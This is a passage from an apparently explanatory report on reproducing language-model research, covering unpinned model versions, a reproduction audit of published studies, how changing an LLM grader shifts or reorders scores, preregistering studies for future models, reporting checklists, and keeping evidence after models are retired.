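| Results | Every reply, score, token count and cost | Paired comparisons need the individual results |

If the tasks resemble those in Artificial Analysis' index, one run would cost about $3,900 for Carbon, $5,000 for Claude and $3,100 for GPT at standard prices. The hardware for GLM would be an additional cost. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is at most 2.2 points.

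The measurement error may be too large to distinguish the closed models. If their true scores were 59, 58 and 57, the standard deviation of those scores would be 1 point and the reliability only 0.17. Adding GLM, with a hypothetical true score of 30, would raise the reliability of the four-row table to 0.98, but the three leading models would be just as hard to tell apart. The company should therefore use the paired results to test the differences between those three, and pay for repeated runs only if a gap of a few points would change its choice.

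## Model versions in research papers

Few research papers record their models in as much detail as the December roster does. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Every study named its model, but only 68 gave the exact version and only 88 gave the date of access.

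If a paper gives only "gpt-4o" but dates its requests, a reader can look up which snapshot the alias pointed to that day, provided the vendor has published the change. At least 90 of the 246 studies gave neither a snapshot nor a request date.

### Unpinned names in code

Programs often request a moving alias such as "gpt-4o" instead of a snapshot. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) searched 200 open-source Python projects for this and four other "code smells", habits that make software less reliable without being outright bugs.

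Half of the projects came from an earlier study. The researchers found the other half on GitHub, choosing recently updated projects that had more than 20 stars and used a language model. Their detector reads the source code without running it and flags lines that match a rule.

The detector found unpinned model names in 72 projects, or 36%. These projects had 2,472 lines with unpinned names, about 34 each, which suggests that developers who start with an alias repeat it throughout a program. The researchers checked 23 of the alerts by hand and found 22 correct. They did not measure how many unpinned names the detector missed, so the true share could be higher. The sample was software in general, and research code may differ.

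In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) found versioning problems in 32.2% of 640 papers on the use of language models in software engineering, and in 40.8% of those from 2025. These problems include unpinned datasets and software libraries as well as unpinned models. Some conferences award badges to papers that share usable code and data, but half of the 34 badged papers from 2025 still had a versioning problem.

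### An attempt to rerun published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to reproduce research that used language models. They collected 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024, and 69 of the papers used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. They got only five of those to run and could not fully reproduce the results of any.

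They ran each study up to 30 times, within a budget of $500. They then estimated the range that contains the middle 95% of results and checked whether the published figure fell inside it.

| Task | Model version in the original | Version in the rerun | Published figures within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Not given | gpt-4-0613 | Neither of 2 |
| Summarising code | Not given | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | None |
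| Writing search patterns | June 2023, in the paper but not the code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | Not given | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | About two-thirds |
| Parsing system logs | Given | Same version | 25 of 32 |

"Not fully reproduced" covers very different outcomes. In the log study, the seven figures outside the range were close to it, and one or two of the 32 figures should fall outside by chance. The security study reproduced well partly because its results were noisy. One precision score ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so almost any published value would have fallen within that range.

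The code translation study by Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the reruns gave between 46% and 55%. The formatting marks in GPT-4's June 2023 code showed that a different snapshot could cause such a gap. However, Angermeir and colleagues had to build the software environment for five programming languages themselves, which could also explain the gap, and their results cannot separate the two explanations.

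The audit's headline result is therefore weak evidence about version drift. Most of the attempts ended before the model mattered:

| Cause | All 85 papers | The 18 that seemed complete |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code or data | 35 provided none, and 15 more were too incomplete to use | 6 lacked necessary files |
| Missing versions | 8 did not name the model at all | 10 gave no exact model version in their code, and 6 had problems with library versions |
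| Retired models | Not counted | 5 used at least one |

Two of the five studies affected by retired models still ran in part, on models that OpenAI continued to offer. The other three also had faulty code or relied on an outside service that had changed. However, these papers were only about a year old, and vendors have since retired many more models.

The audit also does not show that pinning makes a study reproducible. The log study, which reported its model version, came closest to being reproducible, but five studies are too few to establish a pattern.

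### Why the grader needs a version too

When a language model grades the answers, updating it can shift the scores of two tested models and also reverse their order. Suppose a grader in effect rates correctness and presentation out of 100 and takes a weighted average. The old version gives correctness 80% of the weight, while the new version gives it 60% and adds 5 points to every score. The added points raise both models' scores equally, but the new weights can move a model with better presentation ahead of one with more correct answers.

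| Model | Correctness | Presentation | Old grader | New grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 76 | 77 | +1 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 58 | 61 | +3 |

All three scores rise, and B overtakes A. Subtracting the average rise of 3 points from each score would still leave B ahead, 77 to 74. If the evaluator graded A before the update and B after it, B would lead by 4 points, a gap that neither grader would have produced on its own. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, warns against mixing scores from different graders in one leaderboard.

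Real changes of grader have had similar effects. *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, compared GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as graders of the same answers. GPT-4.1 gave all nine models higher scores, by 1.21 to 6.67 points. The top three kept their order, but some adjacent models lower in the ranking swapped places.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 hosted models mark 977 Portuguese student essays on a 1,000-point scale. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and marks shifted between versions in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on average, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' marks drop sharply even if their writing had not changed.

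The choice of grader matters less when answers are short and definite. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade stored answers that GPT-5.4 had already graded on 22 cybersecurity tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

Open-ended answers leave far more to the grader, and pinning a grader makes it consistent but not necessarily right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five graders 4,000 saved Chatbot Arena battles between nine models, which form 36 pairs. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed 2 of these pairs relative to the human votes, while GPT-6 Luna's reversed 15. Luna's grades may reflect different criteria from those of Arena voters, but an evaluator who pinned Luna would have got a very different leaderboard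 from one who pinned Haiku or Flash-Lite.

In these comparisons the grader was a different model, or ran on a host that could have changed something else. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, isolated the effect of an update by running old and new versions of three open-weight models themselves. The models scored proposals for machine learning research. Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change, which call for different responses:

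| Change | What the evaluator sees | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores shift but keep their order | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some answers change places | Grade everything again |
| Resolution | Most answers get the same score | Do not use the new grader |

After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The update would have replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. For the Qwen and Gemma updates, the figures were 37% and 39%, some of which is probably ordinary noise. Zhang and Yang suggest first testing a new grader on a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 requests.

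Regular checks can be smaller. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have caught four of the five shifts, but catching the smallest, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays.

The grading prompt also needs a version. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent change in grading policy by telling the same model to grade more strictly. A record of the grader should therefore include its identifier, settings and full prompt. Without saved examples to regrade, an evaluator can't tell whether the grader or the tested model has changed. This problem also affected the June 2026 claim about GPT-4o.

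### Preregistering for the next model

A researcher can pin a model and still try prompt after prompt, then report only the one that gave the desired result. This is a form of *p-hacking*, adjusting an analysis until it appears to find an effect. Scientists often guard against p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their plan before they collect data, but this offers little protection when anyone can query the model in advance.

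Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study for a model that does not exist yet. Researchers first use current models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis, then register the full plan and a rule that determines which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the plan on it and report the result.

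Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in each of 100 food diaries had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so a claim that some treatment had reduced eating on that day would be wrong.

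One study used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations that varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of items per request. Some prompts deliberately nudged the model toward a false conclusion. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the researchers checked whether it did so again on the next model that gave usable answers.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
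|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects with a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked by moving to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |

The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false effects on the last model before registration, only one did so again on Grok 4.20.

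Chance probably explains much of the diary result. A model that guessed at random on 100 diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable diary runs reached 53%, while 27% of the false effects carried over to the next model. A configuration that had produced a false effect with one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one with the next. For the peer reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of those distortions persisted.

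This does not undermine the proposal, since p-hacking often works by selecting lucky results and the protocol allows only one new attempt. But that attempt can also be lucky. With the threshold at 53%, about a quarter of the diary runs would still have shown a false effect. Only two runs reached 59%, the level that corresponds to a conventional 5% significance test.

The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

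The main drawback is that researchers cannot choose the model. The first eligible release may be expensive, weak at the task or unable to follow the required format. Two of the 20 models gave too few usable answers in the diary test to count. Researchers can limit this risk by setting in advance a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum rate of invalid answers. The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. The wait is usually short, with a median of about 10 days for the models in the study.

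A plan that fixes the temperature at 0, as most of these configurations did, would not run on the new GPT-6 Astra, which accepts no custom temperature. Researchers who test a model in its first days are also more likely to encounter a temporary fault, such as the image bug in GPT-6 Sol. A registered plan could allow for both problems by specifying substitute settings and a waiting period after release.

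The protocol suits studies that use a model as an instrument, for example to classify documents or grade answers. It can't replace a roster, because an evaluator comparing particular models has to test those models. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Some registries discourage this by blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a set period.

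### What reporting standards ask for

TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical research, calls for reporting the model's name, version and last date of training. According to *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline* (2025), its developers will update the checklist over time. It has 14 main items that apply to all studies and separate modules for different kinds of study. The team developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote over several rounds.

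Readers cannot tell from a model's training date when the researchers used it. Suh and colleagues assessed the radiology studies using items from TRIPOD-LLM and a second medical checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, including the date of access. Another checklist, REFINE, includes the vendor, release date, and version or identifier.

Publishing a checklist has not yet had a visible effect on version reporting. Of the radiology studies published before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared in July 2024, 26.6% gave the exact model version, compared with 28.7% of those published afterwards. However, the review ended that December, so many of the later papers must have been written before the checklist was available.

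Missing version information also affects research that combines earlier results. Zhang (2026) objected in *Same Name, Moving Target* that a review of language models in mental health care treated "GPT-4" as a single model, although the name had covered several snapshots. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed in *Authors’ Reply* that such labels can hide differences. They had collected the version and test date wherever the original papers gave them, but reviewers cannot recover versions that were never recorded.

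### Evidence that outlasts a model

Even a perfect record does not let anyone rerun a model after its shutdown date. Researchers can still keep three kinds of evidence, which answer different questions:

| Evidence | What it preserves | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | What the model produced, ready for new graders and corrected marking | How it would have answered other questions or prompts |
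| An open-weight baseline | A fixed system that can take both old and new tests | How the retired model would have done on the new tests |
| A rerun on a successor | Whether the paper's conclusion holds for a newer model | Whether the original score was correct |

In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it reached the English ones. Sunkavalli could still compare the model with its successor using the complete set of saved Portuguese marks, but had no way to obtain Claude Sonnet 4's English marks.

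An open-weight baseline helps detect changes in the test itself. If an evaluator reruns the same model files with the same software and the score falls by 5 points, something in the questions, test setup or grader must have changed. Evaluators can also use the baseline to compare a retired closed model with a new one, if each was tested alongside it. This comparison is only approximate on new questions, because the gap between the baseline and the retired model may differ from one test to another. Angermeir and colleagues suggest comparisons with open models as protection against model retirement, but about half of the 85 papers they studied had none.

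Rerunning a study on a later version of its model tests whether the study's general claim holds more than whether its exact numbers can be reproduced. One of the five studies that ran, by Ahmed and colleagues, had reported that adding certain information about a program to the prompt improved a model's summaries of code. On the substitute version of GPT-3.5, the method still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. The finding may have been correct for the original model, but it was poor advice for anyone using the later one.

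Rerunning a benchmark on a successor model is most informative while the older model is still available. The researcher can then give both models the same questions on the same days, with the same grader, and measure how far they differ. Once the older model is no longer available, any difference between its saved results and the successor's new ones could also come from changes in the test setup.
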